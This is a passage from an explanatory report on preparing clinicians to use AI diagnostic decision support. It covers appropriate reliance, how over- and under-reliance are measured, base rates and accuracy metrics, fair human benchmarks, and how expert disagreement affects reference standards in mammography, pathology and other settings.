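# Introducing clinicians to AI decision support with human benchmarks and labelled edge cases

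## What is appropriate reliance on a medical AI system?

AI decision-support systems analyse data about a patient, such as an X-ray or a set of laboratory results, and give a clinician advice on diagnosis or treatment. The clinician makes the decision and is responsible for it. Both the advice and the clinician's own judgement are sometimes wrong, so clinicians need to be able to accept good advice and reject bad advice. Hospitals and developers can prepare them for this before they use a system with patients, which researchers call onboarding. Most of the research on clinicians working with AI concerns diagnosis. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 88 dealt with diagnostic interpretation and 26 with treatment decisions.

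Breast cancer screening is a typical setting. In March 2024 a US academic hospital introduced Transpara, an AI tool for reading screening mammograms (X-rays of the breast). According to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, ten specialist radiologists with 5 to 21 years of experience read the images there, and none of them had used such a tool before. The tool only advised the radiologists, who decided whether to recall each woman for further tests.

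*AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes what a tool of this kind shows a radiologist. Circles mark suspicious soft tissue and diamonds mark calcium deposits, each with a score. The whole examination also gets a risk category, which is low if the highest score is under 40 and very high if it is 80 or more. The release reports an experiment in which 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. Reading unaided, seven of the 12 recalled a 52-year-old woman who did not have cancer. The AI tool rated her low risk.

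Appropriate reliance means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Advice is right when it agrees with the reference standard, the answer that researchers treat as correct, such as a biopsy result or some years of follow-up without a tumour. Suppose a radiologist is about to recall a woman who does not have cancer, then sees that the software gave the woman a low score. If the radiologist drops the recall, she has followed correct advice. If she recalls the woman anyway, she has rejected correct advice, which is under-reliance. If she accepts a low score for a woman whose cancer the software missed, she has followed wrong advice, which is over-reliance. The radiologist does not have the reference standard when she decides.

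### Trust and reliance

The idea of appropriate reliance is older than medical AI. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on autopilots, ships and factories, and found that people relied on automation too much in some cases and too little in others. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

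Their review also distinguished trust from reliance, a distinction that later researchers have kept: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, time and self-confidence also affect it. A radiologist with a long list of images still to read may follow a tool that she does not much trust. One who trusts the tool may still overrule it on an image where she can see the lesion herself.

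Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for watching what clinicians do, but they are the usual method. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 used self-reports and only 6 measured calibration, such as whether trust was higher when the advice was correct. The reviewers warn against reading a rise in reported trust as a sign of better reliance.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See also call for resolution, meaning that trust should change noticeably when capability changes. A radiologist who expects the system to be right about nine times in ten on every image may be perfectly calibrated on average but unable to tell which images it is likely to get wrong. "Calibrated trust" here therefore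 means trust that rises and falls with the system's reliability on the case at hand.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) argue in *Who Should I Trust* that appropriate reliance depends on whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right on each case. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right on an unclear image and the radiologist has a 50% chance, the AI's doubtful suggestion is still the better one to follow. People are poor judges of their own chances, as Ma and colleagues note, so this comparison is hard to make unaided.

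### How researchers measure reliance

To measure reliance, researchers sort each decision by two facts: whether the advice was right and whether the clinician followed it.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

How often clinicians agree with the AI does not, on its own, show whether their reliance is appropriate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula for this "agreement fraction" as the number of decisions that match the system's, divided by all decisions. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* with an AI system that makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, of which seven are right. A person follows seven of the ten, so her agreement fraction is 70%. If she follows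 the seven right ones and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten of her decisions are correct. If she instead follows the three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four are correct.

In the same example, a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong and follows seven recommendations at random can expect to be correct 58% of the time, compared with 70% if she followed them all. General scepticism therefore lowers accuracy whenever the AI does better than chance. Rejecting more advice helps only if most of the rejected advice is wrong.

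*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and compares people's results with those of an ideally rational decision-maker on the same task. It attributes part of the shortfall to following the AI too often or too rarely, and the rest to failing to distinguish cases where the AI should be followed from cases where it shouldn't. This matters for onboarding because an average accuracy figure might correct how often a clinician follows the AI, but it gives no information about which cases to doubt.

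The two-by-two table has a weakness of its own. When a clinician's decision matches the AI's, she may have relied on it, or she may have reached the same answer by herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by recording a first answer before the advice appears and a second answer afterwards. They then look only at cases where the first answer and the advice differ, and compute two ratios:

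- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the original answer.

A perfect user would score 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues tried the method on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. By design, half of the advice was wrong. Participants who saw the advice without explanations kept their correct answers against wrong advice 72% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to the correct one on good advice only 30% of the time. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it, and nobody could tell from those two figures alone how much good advice they had rejected.

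Researchers still disagree about what counts as over-reliance. Suppose a radiologist misses a cancer on her first reading, then sees a low AI score and keeps her decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, found that the older convention classes this as over-reliance because the final decision matches wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because she would have missed the cancer anyway. The older convention is a reasonable way to count final decisions that match wrong advice, but it overstates the AI's influence because it includes errors that clinicians would have made alone. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so these methods have had little testing on people with expertise in the task.

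Asking for a first answer has drawbacks too. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many workplaces nobody decides independently before seeing the AI output, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. Reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases, often avoid the second problem by leaving time between the readings without and with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with AI. Among cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%.

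### What "90% accurate" means for 1,000 patients

The table above groups all wrong advice together. In medicine, a false alarm and a missed disease are very different errors, but a single accuracy figure combines them. For example, in a group of 1,000 patients, 10 of them ill, an AI system might give the correct output for 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
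| AI raises an alarm | 9 true positives | 99 false positives | 108 |
| AI gives the all-clear | 1 false negative | 891 true negatives | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom the system raises an alarm (9 of 10, or 90%). Specificity is the share of healthy patients who get the all-clear (891 of 990, also 90%). Both start from the patient's true condition, which the clinician does not know. She knows the AI's output, so it is more useful for her to know how often each output is wrong. The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are false (99 of 108, or about 92%). The false omission rate is the share of all-clears that are wrong (1 of 892, or about 0.1%).

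A system with 90% sensitivity and specificity can be wrong in nine alarms out of ten when healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, because a small error rate among the healthy produces far more alarms than the disease does. Many people find this hard to believe, and doctors also make mistakes with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which physicians were asked for the chance that a patient with a positive test is ill and gave the test's sensitivity instead. Counts of people, like those in the table, are a common remedy, though readers still have to do some arithmetic.

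The false discovery rate also changes with the group of patients, even when the software stays the same. About 0.4% of women in North American breast screening have breast cancer, according to a figure the Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe used in comments to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). At that rate, the system in the example would produce about 28 false alarms for every true one, whereas in a test set like RSNA's, where half the women had cancer, it would produce nine true alarms for every false one. A radiologist who learned to use the system on such a set would trust its alarms far too much in screening.

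Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The example system is correct for 900 of the 1,000 patients, or 90%. A program that called everyone healthy would be correct for 990, or 99%, but would find no ill patients. Similarly, a clinician who rejected every alarm because 92% of them are false would be right far more often than the AI, but she would miss every ill patient. Judging reliance therefore requires weighing the harm from each kind of error as well as counting appropriate decisions. An alarm with an 8% chance of being right is weak evidence of cancer but still a good reason to look again. In RSNA's release on the eye-tracking study, joint first author Jessie Gommers described radiologists doing roughly this, with high scores prompting a second, more careful look and low scores probably reassuring them.

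An all-clear also needs careful interpretation. In the example, it is right 99.9% of the time, but 99% of the patients were already healthy. The all-clear lowers a patient's risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900, which is useful but less impressive than "99.9% correct" sounds.

### What onboarding can contain

Onboarding is the information and practice users receive before they start working with an AI system. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 35 described training and onboarding as conditions for using AI successfully, and 14 proposed strengthening them so that clinicians understand what a system can do and how it fails. These counts measure how often researchers raise the idea, not whether it works.

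Onboarding can include four things, two of which are accuracy figures and human benchmarks. The accuracy figures are the measures just described, and they are most useful when given with the share of patients who are ill in the group where the clinician will use the system. Human benchmarks show people's results on the same task alongside the AI's, which helps because clinicians are poor at judging human performance themselves.

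Labelled edge cases are unusual, borderline or difficult kinds of case on which users learn how the AI tends to perform. A label might cover women with earlier breast surgery, for example, a group the US hospital study singled out for analysis. Such labels only help if the AI's errors follow a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues observe that if the errors were purely random, nobody could learn to spot them, and the best policy would be to follow whichever was right more often on average, the human or the AI.

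Practice cases let the clinician make a decision, see the AI's advice and then find out the correct answer. They can include cases where the advice is wrong, so that a radiologist can see the AI miss a cancer before using it with real patients.

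## What do clinicians want to know before they use an AI system?

Developers can offer accuracy figures, human benchmarks, labelled edge cases and practice cases, but clinicians may also want other information, or want these in a particular form. Researchers have mostly used interviews to find out what clinicians want. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. As well as the reasons for particular answers, the pathologists wanted information about the system as a whole before they started using it: its known strengths and limitations, its diagnostic "point-of-view", and what its developers had optimised it to do.

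The pathologists compared this with asking a colleague for a second opinion. Over time, they learn what standards a colleague applies and how well those match their own. If a pathologist knows that a colleague tends to grade cancers severely, she can allow for that when they disagree. She has no such history with a new AI system.

The same team, at Google, went on to write onboarding materials for the system. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, sorted the pathologists' requests into four groups:

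- Capabilities and limitations: how well the system performs overall, and on the kinds of case that people find difficult.
- Functionality: what information the system uses, such as whether it has the patient's history.
- Medical point of view: who supplied the diagnoses it learned from, and whether it leans towards higher or lower grades.
- Design objective: whether the developers favoured sensitivity or specificity, for example, and whether they meant the system to work alone or with a pathologist.

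### Purpose and point of view

An AI system learns from particular people's judgements and so reflects their point of view. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by severity and often disagree about the grade, so the reference standard is an expert opinion. The onboarding materials explained that specialists in urological pathology had supplied this standard. One pathologist said afterwards that, without knowing how well the model agreed with specialists, "I may have been more apt to ignore the model".

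The design objective matters because errors differ in their consequences. The pathologists objected far more to missed tumours than to false alarms, since they could check a false alarm themselves but nothing would draw their attention to a tumour the system missed. The developers then adjusted the model to miss fewer tumours. Some pathologists also found it particularly alarming when the system wrongly assigned the most severe cancer pattern, because some grades affect prognosis and treatment more than others.

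Doctors who have to fit an AI system into their working day may first ask why they need it. For *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026), Kuang, Fong and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore who had all used the AI tool Lunit INSIGHT CXR with patients. When the tool rated a chest X-ray normal, the doctor could act on that result before the radiologist's report arrived. When it found an abnormality, the X-ray moved up the radiologists' queue. One doctor welcomed the tool because reports could take two or three hours on busy days and an urgent case might be waiting. Another thought an hour and a half was an acceptable wait and questioned the need for the programme.

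Misunderstanding a system's purpose can also harm patients. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels et al., 2026) cites INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. Using it to guide the choice of initial treatment led to inadequate recommendations. A high accuracy figure would not have prevented this mistake, because the figure would have described a different group of patients.

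### Accuracy figures that clinicians can use

Clinicians in all these studies wanted to know how accurate the system was, but many could not use the figures that developers usually report. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), interviewed 12 health professionals and four students. Ten of the professionals were physiotherapists or occupational therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation; the other two were a speech therapist and a medical social worker. The participants saw onboarding slides for a system that assesses stroke survivors' exercises by judging whether a movement reaches its full range, whether it is smooth, and whether the patient compensates, for example by using the shoulder and trunk to move a weak arm. The slides gave F1 scores of 82%, 79% and 77% for the three judgements.

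An F1 score combines two measures. Precision is the share of the system's alarms that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score stays close to the lower of precision and recall. The system in the earlier 1,000-patient example had a recall of 90% but a precision of only 8%, so its F1 score is 15%.

A therapist cannot tell from an F1 score how often a system makes each kind of error. An F1 of 82% could describe a system that misses 18% of faulty movements and is wrong in 18% of its alarms, or one that misses only 1% but is wrong in 30% of its alarms. A therapist would need to use these two systems quite differently.

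Most of the 16 participants in Lee and colleagues' interviews found it hard to say what score would be enough, but nine named a minimum: three said 80%, two said 85% and four said 90%. The speech therapist suggested that 70 to 80% might do for a reference tool, since the therapist would make the final assessment, but that a system working independently should reach at least 95%. That distinction is sensible, but it came from one person, and none of these figures is a tested safety threshold.

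These minimums may also be stricter than the participants realised. According to the slides, the system performed about as well as a second therapist when the researchers compared both with the therapist who had labelled the exercises. If a second therapist would also score around 80%, a minimum of 90% would rule out a human colleague too. One of the therapists who asked for 90% did not know whether it was possible.

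Participants said that a benchmark, such as how often therapists agree with one another, would help them interpret the score. The slides already contained that comparison, so participants may have been endorsing what they had just seen or asking for something clearer. Either way, therapists need to know how well people do on the same task to make sense of 82%, though it is harder to say how to build a fair benchmark.

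Mingels and colleagues found a similar problem with a different measure when they interviewed eight Dutch hospital clinicians, mostly from internal medicine, oncology and gastroenterology, and eight people who develop or introduce AI in healthcare. The clinicians said they were familiar with performance measures, but they found the "area under the curve" (AUC) hard to apply. The AUC is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It describes how well the system ranks patients across all possible cut-offs, whereas a clinician usually acts on one. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be a poor choice if its balance of sensitivity and specificity did not suit the clinical question.

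Some of the Dutch clinicians therefore asked for sensitivity and specificity, as did a doctor in Singapore, who also wanted to know the reference standard. Work by Cai and colleagues at Google suggests that these figures would help only partly. The pathologists they studied could not use precision and recall to plan how to use the system, because they did not know how their own accuracy compared on each type of case. Even a comparison of pathologists and the model by cancer grade was not enough. The pathologists wanted figures based on their own first impression. For example, if they thought a case was grade group 2, they wanted to know how likely they were to be grading too high, and how likely the model was to be doing so.

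General pathologists sometimes mistake grade group 1, the mildest, for grade group 2, and the model was better at telling them apart. The team therefore used the materials to advise users who were unsure between the two to consider the system's suggestion carefully if it chose grade group 1. In feedback after the study, many participants said this advice was the most valuable part of the materials.

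Clinicians can also draw the wrong conclusion from the figures they ask for. A doctor in Singapore remembered from a briefing that the tool's sensitivity was high, and concluded that an X-ray it called normal was very probably normal. Sensitivity alone cannot support that conclusion, which also depends on how many of the X-rays are abnormal. Kuang and colleagues report a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%, and say that 91.3% of the tool's normal results in an earlier validation were correct. Those figures are consistent only if about half the X-rays in the validation were abnormal. If one in ten were abnormal, about 99% of the normal results would be correct.

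### Difficult cases and unfamiliar patients

Average figures also hide how a system performs on the cases that clinicians worry about most. The pathologists wanted to know how the system handled tissue they found hard to read, including the cribriform pattern (cancer cells that form sieve-like structures) and artefacts (flaws in the sample, such as crushed tissue). The developers could not answer at first because their experts had labelled the slides only by cancer grade. They added more detailed labels later, after the model had stopped improving, to find out where it was failing. The new labels helped them improve the model and tell pathologists about its weak points.

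Lee and colleagues asked the ten stroke therapists which conditions or edge cases a system should handle well. The therapists named abnormal muscle tone, fine finger movements, compensation at the shoulder and unusual gaits, and one asked about borderline cases in general. Two raised problems with the recording, such as a second person in view or a different camera position.

Most of these edge cases are ones that people find difficult, but an AI system can also fail on cases that people don't. Cai and colleagues describe their model marking one half of a single gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, a mistake that no pathologist would make. The model had learned to match visual patterns, not the biology behind them. Clinicians are unlikely to list such errors as edge cases before they have seen one, so developers have to add them. One pathologist found it helpful to know beforehand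 that the system sometimes highlighted artefacts by mistake.

The Dutch clinicians were more concerned with whether a system suited the patient in front of them. They wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developers had left out, such as pregnant women or people above a certain weight. Lee and colleagues' participants similarly asked for a better balance of age and sex and more detail on stroke severity. Such information can show that a patient differs from those in the training data. It is less useful for judging accuracy, although one Dutch clinician wanted the number of patients for this. A large training set often improves accuracy, but test results on similar patients are more direct evidence of it.

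Clinicians disagreed about what should happen when a patient falls outside the system's scope. The AI specialists in the Dutch study thought it safest for the software to block the prediction, or at least to show a warning. Some clinicians preferred to decide for themselves, and one said a strict age limit would make little sense because some people in their sixties function like people over 70 or even 80. Others expected busy colleagues to stop reading pop-up warnings.

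### Time, trials and trust in the institution

Clinicians want a lot of information but have little time to read it. Mingels and colleagues showed participants descriptions of the same model in three existing formats. A Model Card is a one- or two-page technical record, mainly for developers. Model Facts adapts the idea for clinicians and borrows from the boxes that summarise a medicine's benefits and risks. TRIPOD-AI is a checklist for scientific papers. Participants liked the Model Card least and the first page of Model Facts most, but they also wanted the details of the training data that TRIPOD-AI includes. They suggested a short summary inside the clinical software, with more detail for those who wanted it.

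Many also wanted to try the system out. Lee and colleagues' participants proposed a trial period, and one therapist said they needed time to build trust with the AI "as we build trust with our colleagues". The clinic in Singapore had a similar testing period, when doctors could see the AI's results while radiologists reported as usual. Those interviewed appreciated it.

When clinicians try out an AI tool, what they learn depends on what they compare it with. One therapist wanted to check whether an AI's outputs matched what therapists thought, and doctors in Singapore gained confidence when the tool agreed with their own readings or with the radiologist's report. Agreement with a radiologist is reasonable evidence that the tool is right, but agreement with the clinician's own reading is weaker evidence because both may contain the same mistake. A clinician who judges the tool by her own reading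 will also mark it down in the cases where it could have corrected her. Practice cases with known answers avoid this problem, and Lee and colleagues later tested them in an experiment.

In Singapore, doctors' trust depended heavily on people and institutions. Many assumed that regulators and their employer had already checked the tool thoroughly. They also felt safe because a radiologist would eventually report on every X-ray, and several said they would not accept the tool without that. The 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) similarly made their trust conditional on local validation, transparency, institutional endorsement and clear accountability. The Dutch clinicians put more weight on judging for themselves whether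 a model suited their patients.

An employer's endorsement saves clinicians a lot of checking and may be a good reason to start using a system. But calibrated trust requires them to decide whether to follow the advice on each particular X-ray, and an endorsement cannot help with that.

### From stated wishes to better decisions

Interviews are good for discovering questions that developers have not thought of and explanations that clinicians misread. The Google team learned from its interviews that its labels were too coarse to describe the model's weaknesses. But interviews with 16 or 22 people cannot show how common a wish is, particularly when the participants are volunteers. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians and 18 did not take part, and the lead author already knew some of those who did.

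The agreement between the studies is also less independent than it looks. Lee and colleagues drew on *Hello AI* to design their materials, and they asked about edge cases because the earlier work had identified them as important. The Singapore interviews are valuable because the doctors had used the tool with real patients, but a physician interviewed them at their own workplace, which may have softened some criticism.

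Clinicians may also not know what they need. Without prompting, the Dutch AI specialists raised class imbalance, which means that some kinds of patient are much rarer than others in the training data. The clinicians called it very important after they saw it in a sample document. Mingels and colleagues acknowledge that many of the clinicians seemed to know too little about AI to express their needs fully. In Lee and colleagues' interviews, experience with technology did not guarantee understanding. After an explanation of how the system worked, participants tried to predict three of its outputs. An occupational therapist who rated their experience with technology at 6.2 out of 7 got all three wrong, while another with a rating of 3.2 got all three right.

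Most importantly, the information clinicians want may not improve their decisions. For example, a clinician may ask for an accuracy figure, feel reassured by it and then accept more wrong advice. None of these interview studies measured whether the information participants requested would have changed their decisions.

The study for which Cai and colleagues wrote their materials came closest to measuring an effect. Twenty pathologists graded prostate biopsies with and without the AI system. They read the onboarding slides beforehand and received a short summary every week for eight weeks. Of the 17 who gave feedback afterwards, only nine mentioned the advice about grade groups 1 and 2. Those nine graded 78% of cases correctly with AI, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without AI the two groups were closer, at 71% and 69%, so a difference in general skill is unlikely to explain the whole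 gap.

The result is encouraging, but the researchers made the comparison after the study had ended, and they caution that it cannot establish cause. Pathologists who paid closer attention to the AI system might have both remembered the advice and used the system better. Others may have remembered the advice because it happened to help them. Every participant received the onboarding materials, so the study had no group without them to show what difference they made.

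## How can an AI system's accuracy be compared fairly with that of clinicians?

The therapists and pathologists in the interviews wanted human benchmarks, but these can mislead. Suppose an onboarding leaflet gives an accuracy of 78% for the AI and 72% for clinicians. The AI may be better at the task, but the gap could also arise because the clinicians were trainees, or had no access to the patient's history, or because the researchers tested too few cases to measure the difference reliably. Clinicians need to know how the researchers produced both numbers before they can use them.

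### The same cases and the same information

If the AI and the clinicians read different cases, one side may have had easier cases. Reviewers check for this with QUADAS-C, a tool for judging studies that compare diagnostic tests. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that the tool covers comparisons between a model and clinicians. Its questions include whether both sides read the same cases or randomly allocated ones, and whether the people interpreting one test knew the result of the other.

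Even a very large study can fail to measure accuracy if the last question is ignored. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which an AI system produced a list of possible diagnoses. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the AI's first suggestion in 60.9%. They had access to the list when they chose, so these figures measure agreement with the AI, not its accuracy. If a clinician accepted a wrong suggestion, it would have counted as a success for the AI.

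Giving the AI system and the clinicians equal information is harder. In April 2026, *Science* published a comparison of a preview version of OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on real emergency department records. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model had only the health records and the limited information available at the time. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study* notes that the result rests on written documentation alone. The result is good evidence about diagnosis from records, but doctors in the emergency department can also look at the patient and ask more questions, so 55%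 is not an estimate of how often they are right at the bedside.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, an opinion paper, proposes two ways to give physicians and the AI the same information. Researchers can restrict physicians to text and state openly that this handicaps them, or they can give the AI everything the physicians have. The paper describes the second option as technically infeasible, but general-purpose models already read X-rays and scans, so researchers can at least give physicians and the AI the same images in radiology.

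Even when an AI and clinicians are given the same information, the comparison may not reflect normal work. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI models with three pathologists on biopsies from the Kurdistan region of Iraq. Neither the models nor the pathologists had clinical information about the patients. One of the pathologists later re-examined nine difficult slides and would have wanted a further laboratory stain to confirm the diagnosis on all nine. In a hospital, a pathologist could usually order that stain. Equal information is the right design for ranking an AI against people, but a clinician being introduced to the AI also needs to know how well people do with the information they normally have, because she would be giving up that level of performance by deferring to the AI.

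Benchmark reports often omit the conditions under which people took the test. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that test how well AI models interpret images, mostly outside medicine. Only 49 reported a human baseline. Of those, one stated a time limit for the people taking the test and one stated their screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, has a short list of details to report that would suit medicine equally well: the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and any differences between their test and the AI's. For medical AI, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets out minimum criteria for reporting such studies.

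### Which clinicians took the test?

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested radiologists, trainees and AI models on 50 difficult imaging cases. On the nine heart and chest cases, accuracy was 80% for qualified radiologists, 54% for trainees and 32% for GPT-5, then one of the two best AI models. About three months later, the benchmark's developers ran a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, on the same 50 cases, and it outperformed the trainees (CRASH Lab, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). A company could then have advertised that its AI outperformed radiology doctors by leaving out that they were trainees. Because results can change this quickly, any benchmark needs a date and the exact version of the AI.

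The clinicians compared with AI vary widely from study to study. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies, of which five compared AI with specialist physicians and three with non-specialist physicians or nurses. Eight had no human comparison, only a reference standard. In one study, the AI was right in 94.3% of cases and triage nurses in 82.4%. In another, radiologists found all 56 positive cases and the AI found 53. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment* found that only 8 of 71 studies compared AI directly with physicians. One of the eight reported 81% accuracy for GPT-4 and 41–49% for three junior neurologists, which is weak evidence of how GPT-4 compares with a memory specialist.

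For older language models, the result also depended on which physicians they were compared with. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024. The models were about as accurate as non-expert physicians but 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts. Newer models have surpassed these results, but the gap between the two groups of physicians is still a good reason to check how expert the clinicians in a comparison were.

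### Which errors does the score count?

Whether the AI or the clinicians look better can depend on which measure the researchers report. In a study by Cao and colleagues, included in the review of point-of-care imaging, the AI found 70 of 76 positive cases and local radiologists found 25. The review records the AI as more sensitive. However, the AI also raised 198 false alarms among 3,629 negative cases, compared with 25 for the radiologists. Whether 45 more detections justify 173 more false alarms depends on the disease and on what happens after an alarm.

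How confident an answer is can matter as much as whether it is correct. RadLE's second version has 200 cases and allows "I don't know", which scores zero. A confident correct answer earns full points, and a confident wrong one loses the same number. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was nearly level with human experts on plain accuracy. On the confidence-weighted score, the experts had 988.7 points out of 2,000, while the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, had 758. The weighted score is probably more relevant for a tool that advises clinicians, since a confident mistake is harder to catch.

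### When experts disagree about the right answer

All these scores depend on a known correct answer, but in prostate cancer grading that answer is usually a pathologist's opinion. Pathologists determine the grade by classifying the growth of the cancer cells into patterns. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* cites a central review of 96 prostate biopsies that found complete agreement in only 72%. Most of the disagreements concerned patterns 3 and 4, which separate the mildest cancers from more serious ones.

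When one pathologist's grades are the reference, an accuracy score measures agreement with that pathologist, mistakes included. Suppose, as an invented example, that the pathologist grades 10% of slides wrongly. An AI that graded every slide correctly would score 90%, while a second AI that had learned to copy the pathologist's grades exactly would score 100% despite being wrong on 10% of slides. Nobody could tell from the scores that the first AI was better, and above 90% a higher score might only mean a closer imitation of one person.

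Researchers therefore often ask whether an AI disagrees with experts more than they disagree with each other. They usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two pathologists agree on 80% of slides and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement of several grades more than a disagreement of one grade.

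In the Iraqi study, three pathologists and three AI models graded the same 59 slides. Agreement, measured by average weighted kappa, was 0.801 between an AI model and a pathologist and 0.799 between two pathologists, so a pathologist could expect about as much disagreement from the AI as from a colleague. This comparison is fairer than "80% accurate" because it does not treat any one person's grades as the truth.

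The study also shows that the number of errors attributed to a model depends on which expert provides the reference grades. The researchers looked for serious errors, in which a model called a slide benign and the pathologists gave it grade group 2 or higher, or the other way round. They found nine slides on which at least two of the three models made such an error according to both Iraqi pathologists. The third pathologist, a Norwegian specialist who did not know the earlier answers, then graded these nine. With his grades as the reference, 4 of the first model's 5 errors disappeared, as did 8 of the second's 9 and 6 of the third's 7.

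This striking result partly reflects which slides he checked. Re-grading only the slides that an AI seems to have got wrong can only lower its error count. The AI and both pathologists may have made the same mistake on other slides, but nobody re-examined those. A fair second look would include a random sample of the slides on which all three agreed.

Kappa values also need context. The best model's agreement with the main reference pathologist was 0.869 on all slides but only 0.640 on those with cancer, because telling cancer from benign tissue is easier than grading cancer. Muhammad Ali and colleagues warn against comparing kappas between groups of patients with different mixes of grades. A claim that AI agrees with pathologists as well as they agree with each other also depends on which pathologists are compared. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*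 found a kappa of 0.5 between AI and pathologists at one site and 0.4 at another. It cites typical values of 0.4–0.5 between general pathologists and 0.6–0.7 between specialists.

Agreement also varies within a single set of images. When groups of pathologists marked cancer patterns for *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, their agreement ranged from 0.23 to 1.00, and most discrepancies were at the borders between patterns. Expert disagreement therefore limits meaningful scores most on borderline cases, where a clinician is most likely to want help. Developers who drop disputed cases from the benchmark will raise everyone's scores but leave these borderline cases untested.

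Research teams deal with the problem in different ways:

- One expert's grades can serve as the reference throughout. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol, does this and keeps the other pathologists' grades to measure how much they differ. The reference is consistent but inherits that expert's habits.
- One expert can re-grade a sample from every hospital. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* adopts this so that a difference in local grading does not look like a failure of the AI.
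- Researchers can use what later happened to the patients. Muhammad Ali and colleagues regard this as the eventual solution, since it replaces opinion with outcomes, but it takes years of follow-up.

### Case mix and everyday practice

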